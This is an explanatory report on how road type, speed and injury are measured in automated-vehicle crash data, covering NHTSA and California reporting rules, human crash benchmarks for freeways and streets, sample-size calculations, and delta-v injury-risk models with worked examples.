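# Road type, speed and injury in automated-vehicle crashes

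## Crash reports, levels of automation and three measures of harm

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus in which software does some or all of the driving. California has collected reports of collisions involving such vehicles since 2014, and the US government since 2021. Researchers use the reports to study where the vehicles crash, how fast they are going and how severe the injuries are. Much of this research concerns road type. A freeway is a divided road that traffic enters and leaves only by ramps; every other public road is a surface street, whether a quiet residential block or a wide avenue with traffic lights. Traffic moves faster on freeways, and a faster impact does more damage to a human body, but whether automated vehicles injure more people there depends on what researchers count and on which vehicles and crashes enter the records.

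### Level 2 and Level 4

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (software that can drive in all circumstances). Nearly all the crash records concern Level 2 or Level 4.

A Level 2 system, also called driver assistance, steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human must supervise it constantly. On a freeway, for example, Tesla's Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, and the person behind the wheel is still the driver. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set limits, such as one city, and needs nobody ready to take over. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 and can carry passengers across San Francisco with the driver's seat empty. US regulators group Levels 3 to 5 together as automated driving systems (ADS). Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may require a human to take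 over, rarely appear in the data.

Level 2 and Level 4 vehicles crash in different places. In *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) pooled 2,380 federal crash records from 2021 to July 2024 and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into groups of similar cases. Three of the four groups consisted mainly of Level 2 cars. Most of these were Teslas going straight ahead on highways, at an average of 45 mph where the limit was 55 to 65. In the fourth group, which was Level 4, the average speed limit was 28 mph, 47% of the crashes happened at intersections, and 40% of the vehicles had stopped before the impact. The researchers filled gaps in the numerical fields with the most common value, so the averages are rough, but the difference between the Level 2 and Level 4 groups is large.

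Comparing "highway" with "street" crashes in such a file therefore also means comparing Teslas with robotaxis, and supervised driving with unsupervised. The reporting rules add to the problem, because a Level 2 crash enters the federal record only if it is fairly serious, while a Level 4 crash can enter for damage as minor as a dented door. A pooled file would show worse crashes on highways even if the road itself made no difference. Palit and colleagues found that airbags had deployed in most of the highway crashes, but airbag deployment is one of the few criteria that qualify a Level 2 crash for the record.

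### Who reports, and when

The federal record comes from the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since June 16, 2025. Companies file the reports; drivers and police do not. The duty falls on the makers and operators that NHTSA has listed, 106 of them according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice on renewing the scheme. A crash counts if the system was on at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, a window that NHTSA chose to allow for handovers between software and human. What happens next depends on the outcome and on the kind of system:

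| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 | ADS (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs a tow | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
| Less damage, but the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly report |
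| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle | No report | No report |

Each row applies only when no higher row does. The tow, airbag deployment or injury may involve any vehicle in the crash.

NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year and about 5,400 for ADS, even though millions of cars on US roads have Level 2 systems and ADS fleets are tiny by comparison. This is partly because ADS has a lower reporting threshold and partly because manufacturers never learn of many Level 2 crashes. Private owners drive these cars, and NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, notes that a manufacturer whose cars do not transmit crash data may learn of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. A company with good telemetry can therefore report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more. That is one reason to be careful in interpreting the dominance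 of Teslas in the Level 2 data, since Tesla reports come mostly from telemetry.

Before June 2025 the thresholds were lower. ADS operators had to report collisions with any property damage, and a tow was enough to make a Level 2 crash reportable. NHTSA raised the thresholds because reports of minor "fender benders" had proved less useful for finding defects. It designed the new ones to exclude many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated one. It now publishes reports from before and after the change in separate files. An analyst who combines them will see small crashes disappear from the data in mid-2025 because the reporting rules changed.

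In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged that 78% of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles were so small that a reasonable person would not have reported them to police. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents once duplicates were removed. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, and two without a usable narrative. They based their judgement on the narratives of the remaining 736.

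Minor cases made up a larger share of crashes on slow roads than on fast ones. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 18% of crashes on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less and for 44% on roads with a limit above 45 mph, though the faster group had only 16 crashes. A higher threshold therefore removes a larger share of crashes from the slow-street record than from the fast-road record, and makes the remaining slow-street crashes look more serious. It is still unclear how closely the new federal rule matches what police would hear about, as IIHS (2026) said in its comment to NHTSA. Automated vehicles carry expensive sensors in exposed places, so a light scrape may cost more than $1,000.

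California's record is older and, until recently, had a lower threshold for reporting. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*, a manufacturer with a permit to test automated vehicles had 10 days to report, on form OL 316, any collision on a public road that caused injury, death or any amount of property damage. Most published studies of California crashes use these forms, and so include many minor collisions that a human driver would never have reported to the police. The rules changed on April 28, 2026. *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, aligns collision reports with the federal order of June 2025 for both testing and commercial service.

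### What a federal report contains

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* defines the four fields in the federal form that relate to road type, speed and injury, for reports up to May 2025.

The *Roadway type* field has one value for freeways, "Highway / Freeway", which NHTSA defines as a divided highway with full control of access. Surface streets fall under several values, including "Street", "Intersection", "Traffic Circle" and "Rural Road". A crash where two city streets cross counts as "Intersection", not "Street", so counting only "Street" crashes misses many city crashes. No value identifies one-way streets.

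*Posted speed limit* is the legal maximum at the crash site. It describes the road and not the driving.

*Pre-crash speed* is the speed of the automated vehicle alone, as the company reports it. If a pickup rear-ends a stopped robotaxi at 40 mph, the recorded pre-crash speed is zero.

*Highest injury severity alleged* is the worst injury to anyone in the crash, in any vehicle or on foot. The company enters one value for the whole crash and must include allegations even if it has not verified them. Palit and colleagues noted that Tesla's telemetry reports often lack detail on injuries. A car can transmit that its airbag deployed, but it cannot transmit an injury such as a driver's broken wrist.

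### Two injury scales

US police use a different scale, known as KABCO after its five letters, and they apply it to each person in the crash. The federal order has five categories too, plus "Unknown", and the two lists look as though they match:

| KABCO, as police record it | Federal order, as the company reports it |
|---|---|
| K: killed | Fatality |
| A: suspected serious injury, such as a broken limb or severe bleeding | Serious: needed hospitalization or emergency treatment |
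| B: suspected minor injury, visible at the scene, such as a bruise or small cut | Moderate: sought medical treatment, but not in hospital or as an emergency |
| C: possible injury, such as a complaint of pain with nothing to see | Minor: possible injury that needed no medical treatment |
| O: no apparent injury | No injuries reported |

The rows do not match exactly because police officers judge injuries by what is visible at the roadside, whereas the federal categories depend on the medical care that followed. If a passenger with a sore neck and no visible wound goes to the emergency room as a precaution, an officer would normally write C, but a company that goes by the treatment would enter "Serious". If a passenger with a cut forehead goes straight home, the officer would write B, but the federal file would list the injury as "Minor". IIHS has urged NHTSA to adopt KABCO, as have Teoh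 and colleagues. Until it does, comparisons of "serious" injuries between automated vehicles and human drivers will use two different definitions. The mismatch affects comparisons of whether anyone was injured at all less.

### Crash rate, severity share and injury-crash rate

Three measures recur in the research, and people often confuse them.

- The **crash rate** is the number of crashed vehicles per million miles driven.
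- The **severity share** is the fraction of recorded crashes that caused an injury, or an injury of a given level.
- The **injury-crash rate** is the number of vehicles in injury crashes per million miles driven.

If all three use the same set of crashes, a simple identity links them:

injury-crash rate = crash rate × severity share

The reason is that the number of crashes cancels out. Injury crashes per mile are crashes per mile multiplied by injury crashes per crash.

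An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles on a city's streets and 10 million on its freeways, with these results:

| | Streets | Freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 40 | 10 |
| Injury crashes | 8 | 4 |
| Crash rate (per million miles) | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Severity share | 20% | 40% |
| Injury-crash rate (per million miles) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A freeway crash is twice as likely to injure someone as a street crash, but an injury crash is half as likely per mile on the freeway as on the street. The risk per crash is useful for designing airbags or planning ambulance cover, and the risk per mile is useful to a passenger choosing a route.

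Now suppose a new rule removes 20 of the streets' non-injury crashes from the record. The streets then have 20 recorded crashes, 8 of which caused injury, so their severity share doubles to 40%, the same as the freeways'. The streets are as safe as before, and their injury-crash rate is still 0.8.

Teoh and colleagues' counts show the same effect in real data, though less neatly. Of the 736 Level 4 crashes, 75 involved a known injury, a severity share of 10%. Of the 159 that might have been reported to the police, 41 did, a share of 26%. The share rose even though the driving was the same. The number of injury crashes fell by 45% because the researchers judged that some people with slight complaints would not have called the police. The injury-crash rate therefore also depends on the threshold, but less than the crash rate does.

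Waymo's driverless vehicles covered about 50 million miles in those years, and the filter cut their crash rate from about 7.4 per million miles to 1.28. Of the 64 remaining crashes, 14 (22%) involved injuries. Multiplying that share by the crash rate gives 0.28 injury crashes per million miles. Any comparison with human drivers needs a similar filter, because people leave many of their crashes unreported.

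Two of the three measures require mileage data, which the federal order does not collect. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for defects that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and in 2026 it declined to add mileage. Researchers can calculate only the severity share from the federal file alone. Per-mile figures for driverless cars have so far depended largely on Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. California now also requires companies to report their mileage to the state, monthly for testing and quarterly for commercial service, with the first reports due in August and September 2026.

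## Road class: how freeway crashes differ from street crashes

US states publish estimates of the miles ordinary drivers travel on each type of road. The federal file on automated vehicles has no such estimates for those vehicles. Researchers can divide police-reported crashes by the states' mileage to get separate human benchmarks for freeways and surface streets. In all five metropolitan areas where Waymo's researchers have done this, human drivers have fewer crashes per mile on freeways, at every level of injury. But fatal freeway crashes are mostly of different kinds from the crashes police report most often, so a driverless fleet's early freeway record is hard to interpret.

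### The federal road classes

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) classifies public roads by function. Under its *Highway Functional Classification* (2023), arterials carry traffic over longer distances, local roads lead to individual houses and shops, and collectors connect the two. Interstates are the highest class of arterial, and the Secretary of Transportation designates each one, so it is clear which roads belong to the class. The next class, "other freeways and expressways", looks much the same to a driver. A barrier usually separates opposing traffic, no driveways open onto the road, and traffic joins and leaves by ramps or, in a few places, at an ordinary intersection.

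Waymo's researchers count these two classes as freeways and everything else as surface streets. The division is slightly imprecise, because an expressway with an occasional intersection counts as a freeway.

A road's name does not reliably indicate its class. US 290 links Austin and Houston, but in Giddings it has driveways, side streets and speed limits as low as 35 mph. That stretch is an arterial without access control, so it counts as a surface street. US 101 is a freeway in some parts of San Francisco and a city street in others.

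Death rates also vary widely among surface streets. FHWA's *Our Nation’s Highways 2026* (2026) reports 0.57 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on interstates in 2024, 0.89 on local roads, 1.66 on collectors and 1.19 on all roads. The rate on local roads is closer to the interstate rate than to the collector rate. FHWA's *Persons Fatally Injured in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2026) reports that 63% of the 7,558 deaths on collectors happened outside urban areas. Robotaxis work in cities, so a national street average is a poor benchmark for them.

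### What a freeway removes and what it adds

On surface streets, vehicles cross each other's paths at every intersection and driveway. A driver who runs a red light, or turns left into a gap that is too short, can hit another car in the side, where little metal protects the passenger. These crashes are rare on freeways because crossing roads pass over or under them. Of the roughly 4,150 people who died on Texas roads in 2024, 1,050 died in crashes at or connected with intersections and 617 in head-on crashes, according to the state's transport department, TxDOT.

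A freeway's median or barrier makes head-on crashes rare. In TxDOT's *Statewide Traffic Crash Rates 2025* (2026), undivided urban roads with four or more lanes had 303 crashes per 100 million vehicle miles, compared with 155 on divided ones. The divider probably does not explain the whole gap, because divided roads also tend to have fewer driveways and crossings.

Pedestrians are the third group mostly absent from freeways. Streets have crosswalks, bus stops and people stepping out from between parked cars, whereas the law generally bars pedestrians from interstates. Even so, GHSA's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), a report from the association of state road-safety offices, lists 849 pedestrian deaths on interstates and 313 on other freeways and expressways in 2024. These made up 16.6% of pedestrian deaths where the road type was known. More than 80% of the freeway deaths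 happened in the dark.

The evidence is weak for GHSA's description of pedestrians killed on freeways as stranded motorists, construction workers, tow-truck drivers and first responders. Streetsblog's *Why nearly a fifth of pedestrians deaths happen on freeways* (2022) cites an IIHS study of deaths from 2015 to 2017, in which 18% of these pedestrians had come from a disabled vehicle and 1% were road workers. Adding those who were getting into or out of a vehicle brings the total to 21%. This matters to anyone designing a driverless car, because a stopped car on the shoulder would have warned an approaching driver about only a minority of the people killed.

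Freeways add higher speeds and ramp maneuvers. A driver coming up an on-ramp has to match the speed of traffic and find a gap before the lane ends. A driver leaving may cut across two lanes to reach the exit, and a queue on a busy off-ramp can back up into a lane where traffic is moving at 65 mph. Because nearly everyone is traveling the same way, most collisions are light contact from behind or from the side. A stopped vehicle, which is routine on a street with traffic lights, is a serious hazard on a freeway.

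### Benchmarks for five metropolitan areas

*From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides the first human benchmarks made specifically for judging automated vehicles on freeways. All five researchers work for Waymo, which has a stake in how its cars compare with human drivers, but their crash and mileage data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation. An earlier paper, *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), covered surface streets but not freeways separately.

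The 2025 study used every police-reported crash from 2023 in four state databases for nine counties in five areas: Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, and San Francisco to San Jose. The researchers kept only passenger vehicles in traffic, leaving out parked cars, heavy trucks and motorcycles. Arizona, Georgia and Texas publish mileage by road class. California publishes only a total for each county, so the researchers took freeway miles from the federal Highway Performance Monitoring System and subtracted them from the total to get street miles.

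They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human-driven cars collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and a robotaxi operator counts every crash that one of its cars is in. Dividing crashes by miles for humans and crashed vehicles by miles for robotaxis would make human drivers look safer than they are.

Police databases do not reliably record whether a crash happened on a freeway, so the researchers assigned each one in two steps:

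1. They compared the road name in the police record with a list of local freeway names, including variants such as "MOPAC" for Texas Loop 1. A crash on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, which is a freeway throughout, needed no further check.
2. For roads that are freeways along only part of their length, such as US 101, they took the crash's coordinates and counted it as a freeway crash if it lay within 400 meters of a mapped freeway stretch.

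The 400-meter margin must assign some crashes to the wrong road class where a freeway turns into a city street. Such places are a small part of the network, and the earlier method, which relied on road names and speed limits, was cruder.

NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with non-fatal injuries are never reported to police. The researchers scaled up the human injury crashes to allow for this. If 68 reported crashes represent 100 actual ones, the correction raises the human rate by nearly half, which makes any automated fleet look better by comparison. The correction is a national average, but police may well attend a larger share of injury crashes on freeways than on streets. If so, the real gap between streets and freeways is wider than the published one. The researchers did not apply this correction to crashes with an airbag deployment, a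 serious injury or a death. They advise against using the rate of all police-reported crashes, partly because California's database is not required to include those without injuries.

Surface streets had higher crash rates than freeways in all five areas and at every severity level. The street rate was 1.7 to 2.8 times the freeway rate for crashes with any reported injury, and 1.2 to 5.3 times for fatal crashes. The wider range for fatal crashes is expected because a single city has few of them in a year.

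The freeways themselves differed almost as much from city to city. Phoenix had the lowest rates and Atlanta the highest:

| Vehicles in crashes per million freeway miles, 2023 | Phoenix | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.355 | 1.033 |
| Any death | 0.005 | 0.014 |

The fatal rates are 5 and 14 per billion miles (the paper's discussion section gives 4 and 15). In both cities, about 70 vehicles were in airbag crashes for every one in a fatal crash, so the higher fatal rate on Atlanta's freeways came almost entirely from more frequent crashes rather than deadlier ones.

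The city can matter more than the road type. No area's street rate for injury crashes was more than 2.8 times its freeway rate, so Phoenix's streets had at most about 2 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while Atlanta's freeways had 2.4. A fleet that matched Atlanta's human freeway drivers would have been no safer than an average driver on Phoenix's streets. In the journal version of the study, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2026) put Atlanta's freeway rate at 2.3 and the lowest, San Diego's, at 0.7, so the threefold difference between cities remains. The researchers have not established why the rates differ, but they list traffic density, speeds, weather, seat-belt use and drivers' ages among the possible causes.

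Other sources support the direction of the result. FHWA's national figures for 2023, which Scanlon and colleagues also cite, are 1.60 deaths per 100 million miles on surface streets and 0.59 on freeways, a ratio of 2.7. Those figures count people killed, so they are not interchangeable with rates of crashed vehicles. In 2016, Virginia Tech researchers used data from recording equipment in volunteers' cars instead of police reports, and estimated that the crash rate on interstates was a fifth of the rate in urban driving.

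*The internal and external cost of motor vehicle crashes* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of crashes on each stretch of road around Minneapolis and St. Paul and finds highways generally safer than surface streets. Its crash counts for 2003 to 2014 also show that the share of crashes that are severe is a poor guide to risk per mile. About 0.27% of police-reported crashes on primary arterials, the class that includes freeways, were fatal, compared with 0.18% on local roads and 0.31% on minor arterials, which are surface streets.

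Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo have since extended the fatal benchmarks to the 50 most populous US urban areas, again for 2023, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*. They found that passenger vehicles were in fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways.

These ratios make an all-roads average a misleading benchmark. Suppose human drivers in a city have 3 injury crashes per million miles on streets and 1 on freeways, and drive the same number of miles on each, for an average of 2. A driverless fleet that drove as well as they do would have a rate of 1 if it used only freeways, and would appear to have halved the risk. If it used only streets, its rate would be 3 and it would appear 50% more dangerous. Benchmarks for a real fleet also need adjusting for the neighborhoods and hours in which it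 drives.

### Frequent crashes and fatal crashes

Rear-end collisions and side contacts between vehicles make up at least two thirds of police-reported freeway crashes, but they account for well under half of the fatal ones. Scanlon and colleagues sorted the freeway crashes by type, and the ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the five areas:

| Type of freeway crash | Share of police-reported crashes | Share of fatal crashes |
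|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 45–53% | 9–23% |
| Side contact between vehicles | 20–35% | 8–21% |
| Single vehicle | 6–12% | 21–26% |
| Pedestrian | 1% or less | 9–21% |

Secondary crashes, in which a vehicle joins a collision after the first contact, make up another 8 to 18% of police-reported crashes. Head-on and other opposite-direction crashes are rare among police-reported crashes but make up 5 to 11% of fatal ones. They can happen on a divided road when a driver enters by an exit ramp or crosses the median. Motorcyclists account for another 2 to 6% of fatal crashes.

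Impact speed and lack of protection explain the shift. In a typical rear-end crash in slowing traffic, both vehicles are moving the same way with a modest difference in speed. A car that leaves the road hits a tree or the end of a guardrail at close to its full speed, and in a head-on crash the two cars' speeds add together. A pedestrian has no protection. According to GHSA, from 2019 to 2024, 56.7% of crashes in which a vehicle hit someone crossing an expressway were fatal, compared with 1.1% of those in which a turning vehicle hit a pedestrian.

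In the 50-city study by Scanlon and colleagues, the leading types of fatal crash on surface streets were pedestrian crashes, collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes. On freeways they were single-vehicle, front-to-rear and secondary crashes. Developing a car to handle left turns and crosswalks therefore prepares it for the main types of fatal crash on streets, but only partly for those on freeways.

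An automated fleet's good record in minor crashes therefore doesn't show that it prevents fatal crashes equally well. For example, a fleet might prevent 80% of the rear-end and side contacts that human drivers would have had, but have just as many crashes of other types. If those two types are 70% of police-reported crashes, the fleet's police-reported crash rate would be 56% lower. If they are 30% of fatal crashes, its fatal crash rate would be only 24% lower. The 80% is invented, but the 70% and 30% are within the ranges that the researchers found.

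Good driving also helps less in some of the deadliest situations, because someone else creates them. An automated car can avoid causing a rear-end crash by keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead, but it cannot stop a drunk driver from coming the wrong way down its lane. It has to recognize a situation it has almost never encountered, with very little time to react and perhaps no room to get out of the way. It may turn out to do this better than people, since it does not get tired and sees in several directions at once, but rear-end crash statistics cannot show whether it does.

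The absence of fatal pedestrian crashes in a driverless fleet also means little if the sample is small. Even at the highest fatal rate in the study (14 per billion miles) and the highest pedestrian share (21%), human drivers on freeways would have about 3 fatal pedestrian crashes per billion miles, or an expected 0.15 over 50 million miles. Most groups of human drivers would also have none over that distance.

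### How many miles a comparison needs

Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far a fleet must drive before its record can show a real difference from human drivers. Let λh be the human crash rate and λa the fleet's true rate, both per million miles. The fleet's crash count over m million miles varies by chance. For rare, independent events (a Poisson process), the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(λ/m), where λ is the true rate.

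The test has to meet two conditions. If the fleet is really no different from human drivers, a false finding of a difference, in either direction, should come up only 5% of the time. An observed rate therefore counts as lower only if it falls below λh − 1.96√(λh/m). If the fleet really is safer, the test should detect this 80% of the time, which means that the same cut-off must lie at λa + 0.84√(λa/m). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives

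miles (in millions) = (1.96√λh + 0.84√λa)² / (λh − λa)²

On Phoenix freeways λh for crashes with an airbag deployment is 0.355. If the fleet halves that rate, λa is 0.1775, and

miles = (1.96 × 0.596 + 0.84 × 0.421)² / 0.1775² ≈ 73.5 million

If the fleet cuts the rate by 75%, λa is 0.08875 and the distance falls to about 28.4 million miles. Deaths take far longer:

| Freeway outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles to show a 50% cut | Miles to show a 75% cut |
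|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag crash, Phoenix | 0.355 | 73.5 million | 28.4 million |
| Airbag crash, Atlanta | 1.033 | 25.3 million | 9.7 million |
| Fatal crash, Phoenix | 0.005 | 5.2 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Fatal crash, Atlanta | 0.014 | 1.9 billion | 0.7 billion |

To show a given percentage cut in crashes, a fleet must drive far enough that human drivers would have had a fixed number of crashes over the same distance: about 10 for a 75% cut, 26 for a 50% cut and 116 for a 25% cut. Human drivers crash less often on freeways than on streets, so a company needs more freeway miles than street miles to show the same improvement. For the same reason, it needs more miles in Phoenix than in Atlanta.

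The formula is an approximation and is least accurate when crash counts are smallest. A fleet that cuts airbag crashes by 75% would have only two or three in its 28.4 million miles. An exact Poisson calculation puts the chance of detecting that improvement at about 75%, not 80%. The formula also treats the human crash rate as known, although states estimate mileage from samples of traffic, and Scanlon and colleagues did not study the error in those estimates.

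Changes in less serious crashes can be detected much sooner. A 75% cut in police-reported freeway crashes would be detectable after 1.8 to 6.5 million miles, depending on the city. But the same researchers advise against using police-reported crashes, whose mix least resembles that of fatal crashes. Airbag crashes are a reasonable compromise because they are serious enough that reporting habits matter less and frequent enough to provide a useful count within a few years.

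Driverless cars have not yet covered enough miles to show whether they reduce freeway deaths. Waymo's published safety data covered more than 220 million driverless miles by July 2026 (Awan 2026, *Waymo research*). Even if all those miles had been on Phoenix freeways, they would be about a ninth of the distance needed to show a 75% cut in fatal crashes there. A fleet will reach the required distance sooner by pooling its miles from many cities, but the human benchmark must then combine those cities in the same proportions, because the rates differ threefold from one city's freeways to another's.

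## Speed: the posted limit, the speed driven and the force of impact

The speed limit is a poor guide to the force of an automated vehicle's crash, because most of these vehicles are barely moving when they crash. In the NHTSA slides *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) compared speed at impact with the speed limit in 1,426 crashes of ADS vehicles. The average limit was 30 mph, but 63% of the vehicles without a safety driver were stopped, and only 4% were traveling within 5 mph of the limit.

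### Four kinds of speed

Studies of crash severity use "speed" for four different quantities. Two of them, the posted speed limit and the automated vehicle's pre-crash speed, are fields in the federal crash file. The other two, closing speed and delta-v, are not. Closing speed is how fast the two vehicles were approaching each other. If one runs into the back of the other, it is the difference between their speeds, and if they meet head-on, it is the sum. Delta-v is the change in one vehicle's velocity during the impact, so each vehicle has its own.

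Of the four, delta-v most closely reflects what happens to a person inside the vehicle. When a car goes from 0 to 15 mph in about a tenth of a second, the seat has to bring the occupant to the same speed in the same time. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025), a paper on managing mixed traffic, describes delta-v as the best available measure of crash severity short of crash-test equipment.

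Closing speed cannot be calculated from the federal file either. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* include a field for what the other vehicle was doing, such as changing lanes, but none for its speed. Another field records whether data from the automated vehicle's event data recorder exist, but the file does not include the readings. The pre-crash speed is also ambiguous because NHTSA defines it as the vehicle's speed "at the time of the incident". If a car brakes from 65 to 40 mph before hitting something, a company could reasonably enter either number.

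Travel speeds in police records of human crashes may be estimates. The Utah Highway Safety Office, for example, separates travel speed from impact speed, but the travel speed may come from an officer's, a witness's or the driver's estimate. An operator of automated vehicles can read its own car's speed from a log, though it may know the other car's speed only roughly.

Companies can estimate delta-v when they choose to. Waymo (2025) marks the crashes in its public safety data that it judged to have a delta-v below 1 mph, and its release notes describe a review of three collisions with small animals to make this judgment.

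### Delta-v when two cars stick together

A simple model of a rear-end crash gives delta-v from the speeds and masses of the two cars. Suppose a car of mass m₁ traveling at v₁ runs into the back of a car of mass m₂ traveling at v₂, and the two move off together at a common speed v. Momentum before the crash equals momentum after it:

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ = (m₁ + m₂)v

Solving for v and subtracting the speed each car started with gives

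delta-v of the car in front = (v₁ − v₂) × m₁ / (m₁ + m₂)

delta-v of the car behind = (v₁ − v₂) × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the same two formulas to model rear-end crashes. The formulas depend only on the closing speed, which is the difference between the cars' speeds, so the result for the occupants is the same whether the cars were doing 30 and 0 mph or 95 and 65. The two cars' delta-vs add up to the closing speed, and the lighter car has the larger one. If the cars weigh the same, each has a delta-v of half the closing speed.

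Three cases with cars of equal weight show how little the speed of the car in front says on its own:

1. A car doing 30 mph hits a car that has stopped at a red light. The closing speed is 30 mph and each car's delta-v is 15 mph.
2. On a freeway, a car doing 86 mph hits one doing 65 mph. The closing speed is 21 mph and delta-v is 10.5 mph, less than at the red light.
3. A car doing 65 mph hits one that has stopped in a freeway lane. The closing speed is 65 mph and delta-v is 32.5 mph.

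The third case happens to robotaxis. In April 2026, a Waymo stopped for a queue in the leftmost lane of a Los Angeles interstate and a passenger car hit it from behind, according to a federal report republished by Platform Aeronaut, a site that tracks robotaxis. At least one vehicle had to be towed. The report has no entry for the other car's speed, which may have been well below 65 mph if its driver braked.

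Heavy trucks make the third case much worse. If a fully loaded 80,000-pound tractor-trailer hits a stopped 4,800-pound car at 65 mph, the car's delta-v is about 61 mph and the truck's is less than 4 mph.

The model also covers objects that are very heavy or very light. A tree does not move, so a car that hits one head-on at 40 mph has a delta-v of about 40 mph. If the 4,800-pound car hits a 180-pound pedestrian at 25 mph, the car slows by less than 1 mph while the pedestrian's speed changes by about 24 mph. The car's speed at impact is therefore a much better predictor of harm to a pedestrian than the car's delta-v.

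In gentle bumps, real cars bounce apart, which makes delta-v somewhat larger than the formula predicts. When they hit corner to corner, they may slide past each other, which makes delta-v smaller.

### The Interstate 10 crash of May 2024

Using the speed limit in place of the speed driven can be misleading, as a crash on Interstate 10 in Los Angeles shows. Just before 1 a.m. on May 13, 2024, a Waymo Jaguar I-Pace was traveling east behind a box truck, with the automated system driving and a test driver behind the wheel. According to Waymo's federal report, as reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a passenger car came up from behind "at a high rate of speed" and moved partly into the next lane. The car's front right corner hit the Waymo's rear left corner, and the car then hit the center median. An airbag deployed, a vehicle needed a tow, and an ambulance took someone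 to hospital.

Waymo did not give the other car's speed in the report. It told the television station ABC7 that the car was doing about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone, according to The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving robots. Waymo has an interest in the estimate, but the California Highway Patrol also believed speed was a factor.

If the Waymo had been traveling at the limit, the crash would match the second of the three cases, with a delta-v of 10.5 mph. But Waymo reported its car's speed as 34 mph. If both figures are right, the closing speed was 52 mph, and two cars of equal weight that stuck together would each have had a delta-v of 26 mph. That is two and a half times the first estimate, on the same road and with the same speeding driver. Waymo did not explain in the report why its car was going so slowly.

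The Waymo's true delta-v was probably below 26 mph, because only the corners of the cars met and the other car kept enough speed to reach the median. The Waymo, an I-Pace, is also heavy, at about 4,800 pounds. If the other car weighed 3,500 pounds, even a full-width impact would have changed the Waymo's speed by 22 mph and the other car's by 30 mph.

Severity labels can also be unreliable. Waymo first entered the highest injury severity as "Unknown" and changed it to "Serious" after receiving notice of an alleged injury. The Highway Patrol described the injuries to both drivers as mild to moderate, and Waymo said its test driver had reported back pain. Transdev, which supplied the test driver, filed its own report and left the severity as "Unknown", so the crash appears in the federal file twice with different severities.

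### From delta-v to the risk of injury

NHTSA publishes curves that convert delta-v into a probability of injury. *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V* (Wang, 2022) fits them to crashes that federal investigators examined in detail between 2010 and 2015. The curves use a third injury scale, separate from the police and federal scales. It uses medical records to grade a person's worst injury as 0 (none), 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious) or higher. A sore neck is usually a 1 and a simple fracture may be a 2.

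For rear-end crashes, Wang estimated the probability that an occupant has a moderate or worse injury as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(6.1818 − 0.1482D))

where D is delta-v in miles per hour. Every extra 10 mph of delta-v multiplies the odds of such an injury by about 4.4. Applied to the cases above, the formula gives:

| Crash | Speed limit | Speed of car in front | Closing speed | Delta-v | Chance of moderate or worse injury, per occupant |
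|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits another at a red light | 30 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 1.9% |
| Speeding car hits one traveling at the freeway limit | 65 | 65 | 21 | 10.5 | 1.0% |
| Interstate 10, May 2024, if the cars had stuck together | 65 | 34 | 52 | 26 | 8.9% |
| Car hits one stopped in a freeway lane | 65 | 0 | 65 | 32.5 | 20% |

The pre-crash speed is zero in both the first and last rows, but the risk is more than ten times as high in the last. The last three rows share a speed limit, yet their risk ranges from 1% to 20%. A researcher using the federal file would see only the speed limit and the automated car's speed. Minor injuries rise less steeply, and the chance of any injury is 31% in the first row and 59% in the last.

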